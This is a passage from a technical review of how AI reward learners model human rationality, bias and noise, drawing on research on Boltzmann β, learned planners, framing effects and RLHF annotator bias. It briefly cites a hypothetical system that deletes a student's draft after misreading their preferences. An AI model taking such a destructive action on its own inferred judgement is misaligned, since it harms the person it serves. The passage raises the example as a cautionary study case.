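In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a test for comparing two sets of choices. The analyst estimates coefficients for each set and checks whether multiplying one set's coefficients by a single number gives the other's. Suppose an hour of travel lowers the log-odds of choosing a trip by 2 in one group and by 1 in another, and a change of trains lowers them by 0.4 and 0.2. Both of the first group's coefficients are twice the second's, so the groups make the same trade-off between travel time and train changes. If no single number fits, their tastes differ.

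The test can't show whether the factor arises because the first group chooses less randomly or because everything about train journeys matters twice as much to them. This ambiguity is less serious when the same people make both sets of choices, for example in a survey and then at a ticket machine, since they probably care equally on both occasions.

Later models tried to do this for each person. A mixed logit model gives each person their own coefficients, drawn from a distribution across the population. The generalised multinomial logit model adds a separate number for each person's scale, which appears to be the personal β that a learner is trying to estimate. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* builds on this by letting the scale depend on people's characteristics.

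Hess and Rose argue in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* that such attempts are "misguided". They accept that some people choose more randomly than others, but argue that the models only describe the same overall variation in different ways. If Ann's coefficients for time, comfort and price are all twice Bob's, one model represents this as a difference in scale and another as three differences in taste. A better fit doesn't show that the scale parameter has captured randomness, since adding it also makes the distribution of coefficients more flexible.

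Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, point out that when people differ in scale, those with a large coefficient for time also tend to have large coefficients for comfort and price, so the coefficients are correlated across people. A mixed logit model that allows any pattern of correlation already covers this case. They show that the generalised model is a restricted version of this one and, in its usual form, allows correlation from scale but not from other sources, such as people who care more about time caring less about cost. Slides from the Choice Modelling Academy (2025) recommend the unrestricted mixed logit model because it allows for differences in scale, but add that it "of course cannot disentangle" them from other sources of correlation.

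This is usually not a problem for transport planners, because the value of an hour in euros is a ratio, so the scale cancels. But a learner needs the scale itself to give Ann's answers more weight than Bob's. If it treats a personal scale parameter from one of these models as a β, it will give people's answers more weight simply because they care more about everything in the survey.

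## Allowing for systematic bias

A low β scatters a person's choices more widely around what they value, but no positive β can shift those choices to one side. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would attribute this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, but a learner that allows only for noise can't.

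Suppose the student misses nine deadlines out of ten, which means log-odds of about 2.2. If the learner assumes a β of 1, it infers that the student values missing a deadline 2.2 more than meeting it. With a β of 10 the figure is 0.22, and with a β of 0.1 it is 22. Every positive β leads to the conclusion that the student prefers to miss deadlines, perhaps because of a liking for late nights. To represent the fallacy, the learner needs another term:

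log-odds of missing = β × (reward for missing − reward for meeting) + bias

The same record fits a student who prefers meeting the deadline by a value gap of 3, if β is 1 and the bias is 5.2. A single log-odds can't determine β, the gap and the bias all at once, so the learner needs more varied data or a theory of where the bias comes from.

The wrong theory can also do harm. If the learner assumes that the student overvalues the near future, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that then deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

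### Naming the bias and inferring its strength

If the learner knows what kind of bias a person has, it can build that bias into the choice rule and infer its strength along with the rewards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting. In its model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the bias, and the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule. A person who plans to wait for the larger reward can change their mind once the smaller one is close, as in the earlier choice between €80 and €100.

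In a small simulated town, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so her route was poor whichever place she wanted. The model can explain her route if she doesn't foresee that she will be tempted. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

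A simplified version of Alice's walk shows how her route lets a learner distinguish bias from preference. Suppose the shop is three steps from her starting point and the cafe is five. She set out for the cafe, so the cafe's value divided by 1 + 5k must have been larger than the shop's value divided by 1 + 3k. She went into the shop when it was one step away and the cafe was still three, so the shop's value divided by 1 + k must then have been larger than the cafe's divided by 1 + 3k. If k is 0, she would have to value the cafe both more and less than the shop. If k is 1, both conditions hold as long as the cafe is worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much as the shop. Two choices between the same rewards at different distances can therefore reveal a bias that can't be detected from one choice. They don't determine how strong the bias is, since a k of 0.5 also fits if the cafe is worth 1.4 to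 1.67 times as much.

In another test, the learner saw one person eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because they had taken the long way round to get there. This probability rose when the prior on β gave less weight to high noise, so the conclusion still depended partly on that prior.

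Evans and colleagues could not check the model against people's true preferences, so they compared it with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the model, because 27 out of 50 could easily occur by chance. Their other experiments were more informative. When 120 people had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe and knew which places were open, they rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's.

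Without that background, people thought of other explanations. Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. Both the model and the human judges rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences as more plausible than temptation, because temptation explains the behavior only for a narrow range of values, as in the simplified walk. To measure temptation, a learner must therefore find out what the person knew.

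Other researchers have used the same approach for other errors. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two people with the same goals, one of whom believed a robot could move through walls. Each person judged a stretch of route by the rewards along it plus the value they expected from where it ended. By fitting the rewards and expectations separately, the learner recovered the same reward function from both people, up to a rescaling. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a model that inferred both a person's reward and how they understood the task matched the judgements of 100 people better than one that inferred only the reward. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to biases in what people pay attention to.

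But a learner that looks for a named bias may find it in people who don't have it. Psychologists often measure how people learn from feedback with a model that has constant learning rates (how far each new outcome shifts an estimate). When they fit this model to human data, they find positivity bias (learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones) and confirmation bias. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted it to a simulated agent that updated its beliefs correctly, and found the same two biases. The agent's learning rate correctly fell as it gathered evidence, and the biases appeared because the model assumed constant rates.

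The range of possible errors is also very wide. *What are biases, anyway?* points out that the word "bias" covers formally different kinds of object. Even in Evans and colleagues' model, the strength of discounting is a number, a false belief is a probability distribution, and a failure to foresee temptation is a different way of planning, so no single parameter can cover them all.

### What a correct model of a bias is worth

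In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a learner gains by modelling a bias correctly. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, too confident of their control over events, or biased in other ways. Contrary to their expectation, most of the biases, at some strength, made people more informative than error-free people if the learner knew the bias.

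For example, a grid might have a reward of 4 on the far side and a closer square worth either 0 or 1. An error-free person walks to the far reward in both cases, so the learner never finds out what the closer square is worth. A short-sighted person who can't see as far as the large reward goes to the closer square only if it is worth something, so the learner can infer its value from their choice, even though they earn less than the error-free person.

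Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. A driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four reward functions the driver was using, some of which put more weight on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward. Those who planned three or five steps ahead did the same, except that the ones who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake.

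| Steps the driver plans ahead | Average log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, 25% is what the learner would get by guessing. (The log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward, and the last column converts it back.)

Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks a learner can infer nothing about the reward from error-free choices, but can infer it completely from the choices of some biased planner. That planner is contrived, but they prove a similar result for Boltzmann noise. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when teaching robots, though this seems unwise when driving on a real road.

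If the learner instead assumes that a biased person is merely noisy, it can do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. This comparison may exaggerate the harm because it fixed the noisy model's β at 10. In the simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitting β reduced the harm from some biases.

A model of the bias can be useful without being exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that treated the person's errors as noise. So did a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But a learner does need a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from an error-free one. These results also come from simulated people whose biases the researchers chose.

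### Learning the planner from data

Real people have many biases at once, including some that nobody has named, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across sufficiently similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, as they acknowledge, because people often have special rules of thumb for particular tasks. The assumption also doesn't rule out a solution in which the planner and the rewards are both negated.

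They therefore tried two further assumptions. One is that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and the other is that the person plans nearly optimally.

The learned planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and produced a policy. The learner could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its policies matched the person's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards to get the same match.

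When the rewards in 7,000 tasks were known, the learner trained the network on those tasks, then kept it fixed and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, the learner first trained the network to imitate a simulated error-free agent. It then used the network to make a first guess at the rewards in 8,000 tasks, and adjusted the network and the rewards together. The assumption of near-optimality was used only to set the starting point for this joint adjustment.

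The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with seven squares of positive or negative value, where a move sometimes went sideways. One simulated person planned without error. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where a move would lead, one was underconfident about it, one gave in to temptation as Alice did, and one avoided it as Beth did. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score was the share of the best possible reward that a system would earn if it planned perfectly for the inferred reward. The table averages the scores over the six people without noise and the six with it.

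| Learner's model of the person | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan without error | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, nearly error-free | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helped, but that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than the learning improved it. In these simple grids, an exact planner scored 98% for the error-free person, compared with about 87% for the learned ones. The exact planner also did better for people with biases but no noise, even though its model of them was slightly wrong.

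That conclusion doesn't hold for the noisy people, for whom the exact planner usually did far worse. Learning the bias helped most with noisy people who gave in to temptation or took detours to avoid it. With known rewards, the learned network scored about 99% for both groups, while the network that assumed the Boltzmann rule scored about 76%. For people without noise, learning the bias was no better on average than assuming they had no bias. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that allowed for noise, which would have been a stronger baseline.

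When no rewards were known, the score fell to about 3% if the network started from random settings instead of imitating an error-free agent. Yet that version was the best at predicting behaviour. In grids with new walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the error-free person's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the good starting point and 26% for the exact planner. This clearly illustrates Christiano's warning that better predictions don't identify mistakes.

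### Later attempts

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to go directly from behaviour to reward, using examples of behaviour whose rewards are known. One part of the network summarises a few examples of what someone did, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state, including states the person never visited. The behaviour could be a gesture that shows a robot which cup to fetch, rather than an attempt to maximise anything.

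This method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it also inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The inaccuracy of learned planners in 2019 was therefore not a fundamental obstacle. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a proof by Hong and colleagues that, in tasks with continuous actions, tiny errors in a model of behaviour can cause almost unlimited errors in the inferred reward. This is a good reason not to rely on an explicit model.

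With enough data, the method provably makes the best possible use of the behaviour, as long as new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. If the examples come from people who underestimate deadlines and the new user overestimates them, the learner will correct in the wrong direction. The method also needs known rewards, which are easy to get in a simulation. For real people, the learner has to assign rewards and assume that people adopt them, as in calibration.

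*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes to limit the possible errors by assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. A learner that assumes this expects more mistakes in long calculations than in short ones, and gives more weight to choices that a person has thought about at length. The assumption excludes the anti-rational planners without requiring a list of biases, but it would not help much with errors that remain after long reflection.

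### Comparing choices under different framings

A learner can sometimes allow for a bias without modelling it, by changing something that shouldn't matter and seeing whose choice changes. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. 40% allow it when they must opt in, and 65% when they must opt out. The researcher sees each customer under only one of the two policies.

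Under one policy, 40% of customers go against the default by opting in, and under the other, 35% do so by opting out. If the company assigns customers to policies at random, and no one rejects an option because it is the default, these shares add up to the 75% of customers whom the default doesn't affect. Of these, 40/75, or 53%, prefer to share their data.

This calculation also assumes that the default does not change what people want, and that people who choose the same way under both policies are choosing what they want. The second assumption fails for any bias that is present under both policies. For example, an employee who never joins a pension plan because retirement seems far away is consistent but may still be making a mistake.

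The first assumption fails if people sensibly treat the default as advice. *Default as advice*, a survey experiment on Dutch pensions, found that preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points. Without the implied advice, the effect was 11 to 22 points, though the reduction was not statistically significant. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from people choosing whatever takes the least effort.

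Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American company that switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%, so the default made no difference to 63.2% of employees. Of those employees, 77.7% preferred to enrol.

To extend this figure to everyone, the researcher has to assume that whether the default sways a person is unrelated to what that person prefers. Goldin and Reck's data suggest otherwise, because groups of employees who were harder to sway were also keener to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what the researcher assumes instead.

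| Assumption about employees whom the default sways | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49–86% |
| They are no keener to enrol than the rest | 49–78% |
| They want the same as unswayed colleagues of the same age, sex, race and pay | 75% |
| They follow the default because they have less at stake | 69% |
| They want the same as everyone else | 78% |

A researcher can learn more about the people swayed by a default by making the default easier to resist. Suppose, in the data-sharing example, that a simpler form raises the share of customers unaffected by the default from 75% to 95%, and the share who consistently allow data use from 40% to 45%. Only a quarter of the newly unaffected customers (5 of 20 percentage points) prefer to share, compared with just over half of those unaffected before. Most unaffected customers now prefer privacy. This inference assumes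 that the simpler form makes choosing easier without changing what people want.

The people who resist one default may also differ from those who resist another. In a Dutch experiment by de Bresser and Knoef, *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, making it the default to suspend pension contributions shifted choices by 22 points, as did making it the default to double them. The suspension default mainly affected people with low incomes and high pension entitlements. The doubling default most affected impulsive people, but also affected patient people who don't procrastinate.

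Developers who collect comparisons of chatbot replies could use the same calculation by showing each reply first to half of the annotators. Suppose 60% choose reply x when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. If order only attracts people to the first reply, it makes no difference to 85% of annotators, and 53% of those prefer x. This removes the effect of position, but the learner gets the preference of a group, not a β for each annotator. It also doesn't correct for a liking for assertive answers, since annotators who have it will pick those answers in either position.

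### Lowering β where a bias is suspected

A recent proposal keeps β but changes it from one answer to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced an annotator's answer. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls once D passes it. In their main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An answer with a 30% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.05. In practice this is close to a switch that keeps some answers and discards others.

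The researchers took about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases and reduced each to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these labels, and then used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed β of 1 | 1.8% |
| β lowered where the judge suspects bias | 67.6% |

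Fixed βs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as a β of 1 because, as with the student, every positive β gives the biased answer the higher reward when most labels favour it. With three biased labels to each correct one, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if its label has more than three times the β of a biased label. The method still reached 53.5% with five biased labels to each correct one. It did not significantly change scores on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

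The method's success depended heavily on how reliably the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most one percentage point. The researchers had also checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores where it was systematically wrong. The method therefore still needs questions with known answers, though far fewer than if each annotator needed a separate set.

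It's not clear how much the simulated annotators contributed. The judge compares the two answers and labels one as more biased, and β then removes most of that answer's votes. The other answer can then win with only a few votes, however many people chose the one labeled more biased. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random βs, but not with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone. The judge's assessment of the answers was what mattered in a test on a smaller dataset, where a β based only on whether the question was likely to provoke bias did no better than a fixed one.

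Giving a biased answer a low β also treats it as nearly random, even though the direction of its bias is known. If the size of the bias were known too, the learner could subtract it and keep the information in the answer, as with the students who guessed prices too low. Discarding the answer is reasonable when only the direction is known.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

In some cases, it is easy to justify overruling an annotator. One of Horter and colleagues' examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A learner that overrules the annotator is relying on probability theory, and most annotators would probably agree once they saw the argument.

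It is harder to tell whether a preference is a bias. The smaller dataset treats the sunk cost fallacy as a bias, but a person who finishes a dull book because they paid for it may dislike waste. Chan and colleagues treat being more sensitive to losses than to gains as irrational. But if Ann really finds losses painful, a system that corrects for this will recommend gambles that make her miserable.

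Evans and colleagues define Alice's preferences as those she has before discounting, so the doughnut counts as a lapse. Goldin and Reck note that an economist could judge such choices by either the short-term or the long-term view, and their method works with both. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* describes a "hodgepodge" of approaches in economics, from classifying particular choices as mistakes to methods based entirely on respect for choice. More data won't settle which approach is right, because each interprets the same behaviour differently.

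Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model judge overrides what people say they prefer. They respond that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That works well for the Linda problem, where the experimenters had a correct answer to compare with. For sunk costs or a dislike of losses, the experimenters also had to decide what a rational person would want, and the judge relies on their decision. Developers who use such a judge should publish its list of biases and check whose answers it discards, because it could otherwise exclude annotators with unusual values without anyone noticing.

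## Testing an estimate before relying on it

A learner that measures β with calibration questions and then uses it on other questions assumes that a person will choose about as carefully in one task as in another. A developer who takes β from an earlier study makes the same assumption.

### Does β carry over?

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested 291 people aged 8 to 30 and analysed the 247 with usable results from three learning tasks. In the first task, people guessed which of two flowers each butterfly preferred, and a correct guess earned a point 70% of the time. In the second, they looked for gold coins in two boxes, and the coins switched boxes without warning. In the third, they learned which of three keys went with each picture. The researchers' models used β for the butterfly and coin tasks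 and a slip rate for the key task.

After allowing for age, noise in the butterfly task correlated with noise in the coin task at 0.28 and with noise in the key task at 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. Noise in the coin and key tasks was almost uncorrelated (0.04). Even a correlation of 0.28 is of little use for judging individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 37% of the noisiest quarter in one task will be in the noisiest quarter in the other, compared with 25% by chance.

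Imprecise measurement doesn't explain all of this. Eckstein and colleagues also simulated people who each had the same parameters in every task, and analysed their choices in the same way. The simulated people's noise levels agreed across all three tasks, and for two of the three pairs of tasks they agreed significantly better than the real people's did.

The size of β also differed between the tasks. The average noise (1/β) was 0.33 with the coins and 0.095 with the butterflies, so a learner that used β from one task in the other would be wrong by a factor of more than three. Some of the noise with the coins may be sensible, since checking the other box now and then is useful when coins can move. People may also have cared more about the points in one task, which would raise β there.

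Later evidence is mixed. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave five tasks to 548 people online. The highest correlation between two tasks' β-like parameters was 0.23, which rose to 0.35 when the researchers fitted both tasks in one model that allowed for measurement error. When 115 people repeated the tasks two weeks later, the average reliability of all the parameters was 0.43, or 0.64 with the joint method. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives the usual standards as 0.5 for two measures of the same trait and 0.8 for a retest.

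*Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence for a stable trait. Among 93 people aged 12 to 42, noise in one task correlated with noise in two others at 0.43 to 0.52. These figures aren't adjusted for age, but age probably explains little of them, because its correlation with noise in the first task was only 0.24. A single β would still have been misleading, because people who responded consistently to good outcomes in one task tended to respond less consistently to bad outcomes in another.

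*People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between 38 people's noise levels in a perceptual task and in a value-based task. People ranked similarly by noise in both tasks, but 33 of the 38 were noisier in the value-based task, so a noise level estimated in one task could not be used unchanged in the other.

Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, analysed 55 paid choices between lotteries by each of 1,224 Canadian school students. Their model estimates the probability that a student makes enough effort for an answer to reflect a preference, much like a slip rate that varies between questions. A student's general tendency to make this effort predicted how noisy their choices were in a different kind of lottery task and how well they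 did on a low-stakes numeracy test. The task also mattered, as a simpler question format raised the median student's probability of making enough effort by 30%. Ignoring effort distorted the estimates of students' preferences, with the median estimate of risk aversion off by about 50% on the harder format.

Consistency scores have similar problems. For *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) had 148 people divide money between themselves and a friend, twice in one session. Afriat's index had a reliability of 0.43 to 0.52 when the format stayed the same and about 0.4 when it changed. In the Dutch data that Choi and colleagues used, scores from two halves of the test had a correlation of 0.50, though a full-length test would be more reliable. Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to people having similar scores,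 which makes them hard to rank. At a reliability of 0.5, about half of the people in the lowest quarter would score above that quarter on a retest.

People seem to have a weak general tendency to choose carefully or carelessly, but a learner can't copy β from one task to another. Calibration questions should match the real ones in difficulty, format and stakes, and the learner should treat the resulting β as a rough starting estimate.

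### Letting β vary with the question

If people are more reliable on some questions than on others, a model can account for this by giving each person more than one β. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) make β depend on the pair of options being compared. They simulated four annotators, each most reliable on a different part of a task, and trained simulated robots on the annotators' comparisons.

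| Whom the learner asked | Reward for balancing a pole | Reward for walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random annotator | 396 | 259 |
| The annotator with the highest β for the question | 756 | 890 |

The improvement is clear for walking but less certain for balancing, because the rewards for balancing varied so much over five runs. The learner also received every β as an input, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be possible with real people.

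Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes β depend on the situation. In this model, both β and the reward are weighted sums of the same features, and only their product affects behaviour. Swapping the two sets of weights therefore leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. For example, Ann would behave the same way whether she cares about speed and chooses most carefully near walls, or cares about walls and chooses most carefully at speed. Lerner notes that one person's behaviour can't show which parameters describe the reward and which describe the errors, and so assumes that several people share a reward. The paper reports only one small simulation and no tests on people.

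The problem is worse if β can take any value on any question. Suppose Ann's log-odds of choosing the better option are 2 on a cooking question, 1 on a film question and 0.5 on a medical question.

| Explanation | Cooking | Film | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is equally careful about all three | β = 1, gap = 2 | β = 1, gap = 1 | β = 1, gap = 0.5 |
| Ann cares equally about all three | β = 2, gap = 1 | β = 1, gap = 1 | β = 0.5, gap = 1 |
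| Ann cares most about medicine but finds it hardest | β = 4, gap = 0.5 | β = 1, gap = 1 | β = 0.25, gap = 2 |

The learner can choose any positive gap for each question and then choose a β that fits Ann's choices. As in the earlier model of attention without defaults, her choices then show only which option she prefers, and they don't show that if β can be negative. This flexibility brings back the circularity that the Boltzmann rule was meant to restrict.

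To prevent this, the learner must stop β from varying as freely as the reward. It could use one β for all medical questions, which would let it compare reward gaps across those questions. But each topic's reward scale would still be ambiguous. To compare medicine with cooking, the learner needs a link between the topics, such as questions with known reward gaps, options that appear in both topics, or a reward formula that covers both.

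Adding people who share Ann's reward solves only part of the problem. If Bob's log-odds are 1 on the cooking question and 0.5 on the medical one, Ann's β is twice his for cooking and equal to his for medicine. These ratios are enough to weight their answers within each topic, but they don't show whether Ann is more careful about cooking than about medicine, because everyone may find medicine hard.

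Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a shared reward formula as the link. They divided the annotators in PRISM into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each pairing of group and topic. Their reward is a weighted sum of 3,072 features from a language model, with the same weights for every topic. If people care more about accuracy in medical answers than elsewhere, the stronger preference may be counted as greater rationality.

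They also set β to 1 for every group in the first topic. Fixing one group's β would have been enough to set the scale, so by fixing the other 13 they assumed that all groups are equally reliable on that topic. In a separate simulation, their method tolerated errors in β, but they tested only overstated values and used them only to choose questions and annotators. The simulation doesn't show what happens when the wrong β is also used to calculate the reward.

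### Recover a known β

Before using a method on people, a developer should simulate people with known βs and check whether the method recovers them. Pike and colleagues did this by generating artificial choices from their fitted parameters and fitting the model to those choices. For most parameters, the correlation between the original and recovered values was above 0.75. The lowest, 0.46, was for reward sensitivity in a version of the mouth task from depression research that used moving dots instead of faces. A clinician who used that estimate would be relying on a number that the method recovers poorly even when its model is correct.

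A high correlation between the estimated and true βs isn't enough, because estimates that were all double the true values would correlate perfectly. The developer should also compare the values themselves. The test should use as many answers per person as real people will give, and βs as close together as those the method has to distinguish.

The simulation should then include people who break the model's assumptions, for example by making slips, sharing a bias or holding minority tastes. If the method gives a β of 0.6 to a careful simulated person with minority tastes, the developer knows that a β of 0.6 for a real annotator may not mean the annotator is careless.

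### Predict choices the learner hasn't seen

The next check is to fit the model to some of the choices and predict the rest. Holding out a whole topic or format is a stronger test than holding out random answers, which come from the same topics and session as the answers used for fitting. Belzil and Jagelka, for example, used choices between two lotteries to predict choices among several. The developer should also compare the model with one that gives everyone the same β, and check that people choose an option about 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%.

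A learner has good reason to reject a model that predicts poorly, but it can't conclude from good predictions that the model's β is right. All three explanations of Ann's answers about cooking, films and medicine predict exactly the same choices, so if the learner holds out half of her answers, the three will do equally well on that half.

To distinguish the three explanations, the learner needs a test for which their predictions differ. Suppose the learner knows that one medical answer is worth 1 more than another. Under the three explanations, Ann would pick the better answer 73%, 62% and 56% of the time, respectively. This test works only because the learner knows the difference in value from a source other than Ann's choices.

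### Ask the same question again

A fitted model also predicts how often people will repeat an answer. If Ann picks x with probability p, she gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| β × gap | Same answer twice (no slips) | Same answer twice (10% slips) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 59% |
| 2 | 79% | 73% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |

If Ann repeats herself less often than the model predicts, the estimate of β or the gap is too high, or her tastes have changed. If she repeats herself more often, she may remember her first answer. In *Experience and rationality under risk* (2020), researchers adjusted a choice until people were nearly indifferent between the options, then had them choose again. People made the same choice 70.8% of the time, while the Boltzmann rule predicts 50% for a gap of zero. People who pick one option 82% of the time would repeat themselves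 at the observed rate, so either the gaps were larger than they seemed or something other than value made people repeat themselves.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) count noisy choice as only one of six common reasons people change their answers. Asking about something stable rules out some of the others. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (2026) asked people about their life values, which usually take years to change, and repeated the questions within minutes.

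### Change the prior and the anchor

The last check is to change the assumptions that set the scale, such as the spread of utility gaps in the prior, and see whether the learner's decisions change along with β.

Changing an anchor can reverse a comparison. Suppose the data show only that one group is twice as careful about medicine as about cooking, while another group is equally careful about both. If the developer sets β to 1 for both groups in cooking, the first group looks twice as reliable as the second on medicine. If the developer instead sets β to 1 for both groups in medicine, the first group looks half as reliable as the second on cooking. Both versions fit the data equally well, and neither shows which group is more reliable overall.

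### How much a small error in the model can matter

Even a model that passes these checks will be slightly wrong about people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two results about how far such errors can distort the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows the more they differ.

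The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. It shows that even if the model's error in predicting a person is arbitrarily small in every situation, the reward the learner infers can be far from the person's true reward. The squared distance between the two can be more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose Ann sets a dial that runs from 0 to 1 to 0.9, and the learner infers that she likes high settings. But suppose people who like low settings are also strongly drawn to a tiny range around 0.9. They rarely choose it because it is so narrow, so a model that leaves out this quirk still describes their behavior almost exactly. Since Ann did choose it, she probably likes low settings, the opposite of what the learner inferred. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the proof relies on a quirk located exactly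 where the data happen to fall.

In Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the divergence. The theorem requires each action's log probability to curve downwards by at least c as the reward changes. Roughly, this means that if raising one reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. They give a simple navigation task that fails this condition, and warn that relying on the bound there could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

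Even when the condition holds, the bound can be loose. For one Boltzmann choice between two options, the curvature is β² × p × (1 − p), the same as the Fisher information in an answer. If β is 1 and the gap could be as large as 4, c is about 0.018, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of about 1 in the gap. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that short-sightedness causes. If a person has four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, but the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, that bound is 40, which is far too large to be reassuring.

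The learner also can't use ordinary choices to measure the divergence, because the divergence depends on what the model predicts given the person's true reward. Suppose Ann has a β of 1 and a gap of 1, but the learner assumes a β of 2. It infers a gap of 0.5 and predicts her choices perfectly. Given her true gap, its model predicts that she picks the better option 88% of the time instead of 73%, a divergence of 0.08. To detect this error, the learner needs choices made under a known reward. The theorem also assumes that the data determine a unique reward once the model is right, which excludes the ambiguities that make β hard to estimate.

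The experiments are more encouraging. In simulated grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, smaller errors in the model of the human went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game, who often crashed because they did not allow for gravity. They trained a network to imitate the players, treated it as the true model, and mixed more of it into the learner's model at each step. The inferred reward improved as the model did. But the only unknown in this test was the position of the landing pad, and developers modelling real people cannot move their model directly towards the correct one in this way.

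The learner's errors are also not usually small. In a simulation by Chan and colleagues, a learner that treated a short-sighted person as merely noisy inferred that a nearby reward was worth almost as much as a larger one further away. Across their simulations, assuming the wrong kind of human error did far more harm than differences between the biases themselves.

### Acting while β is uncertain

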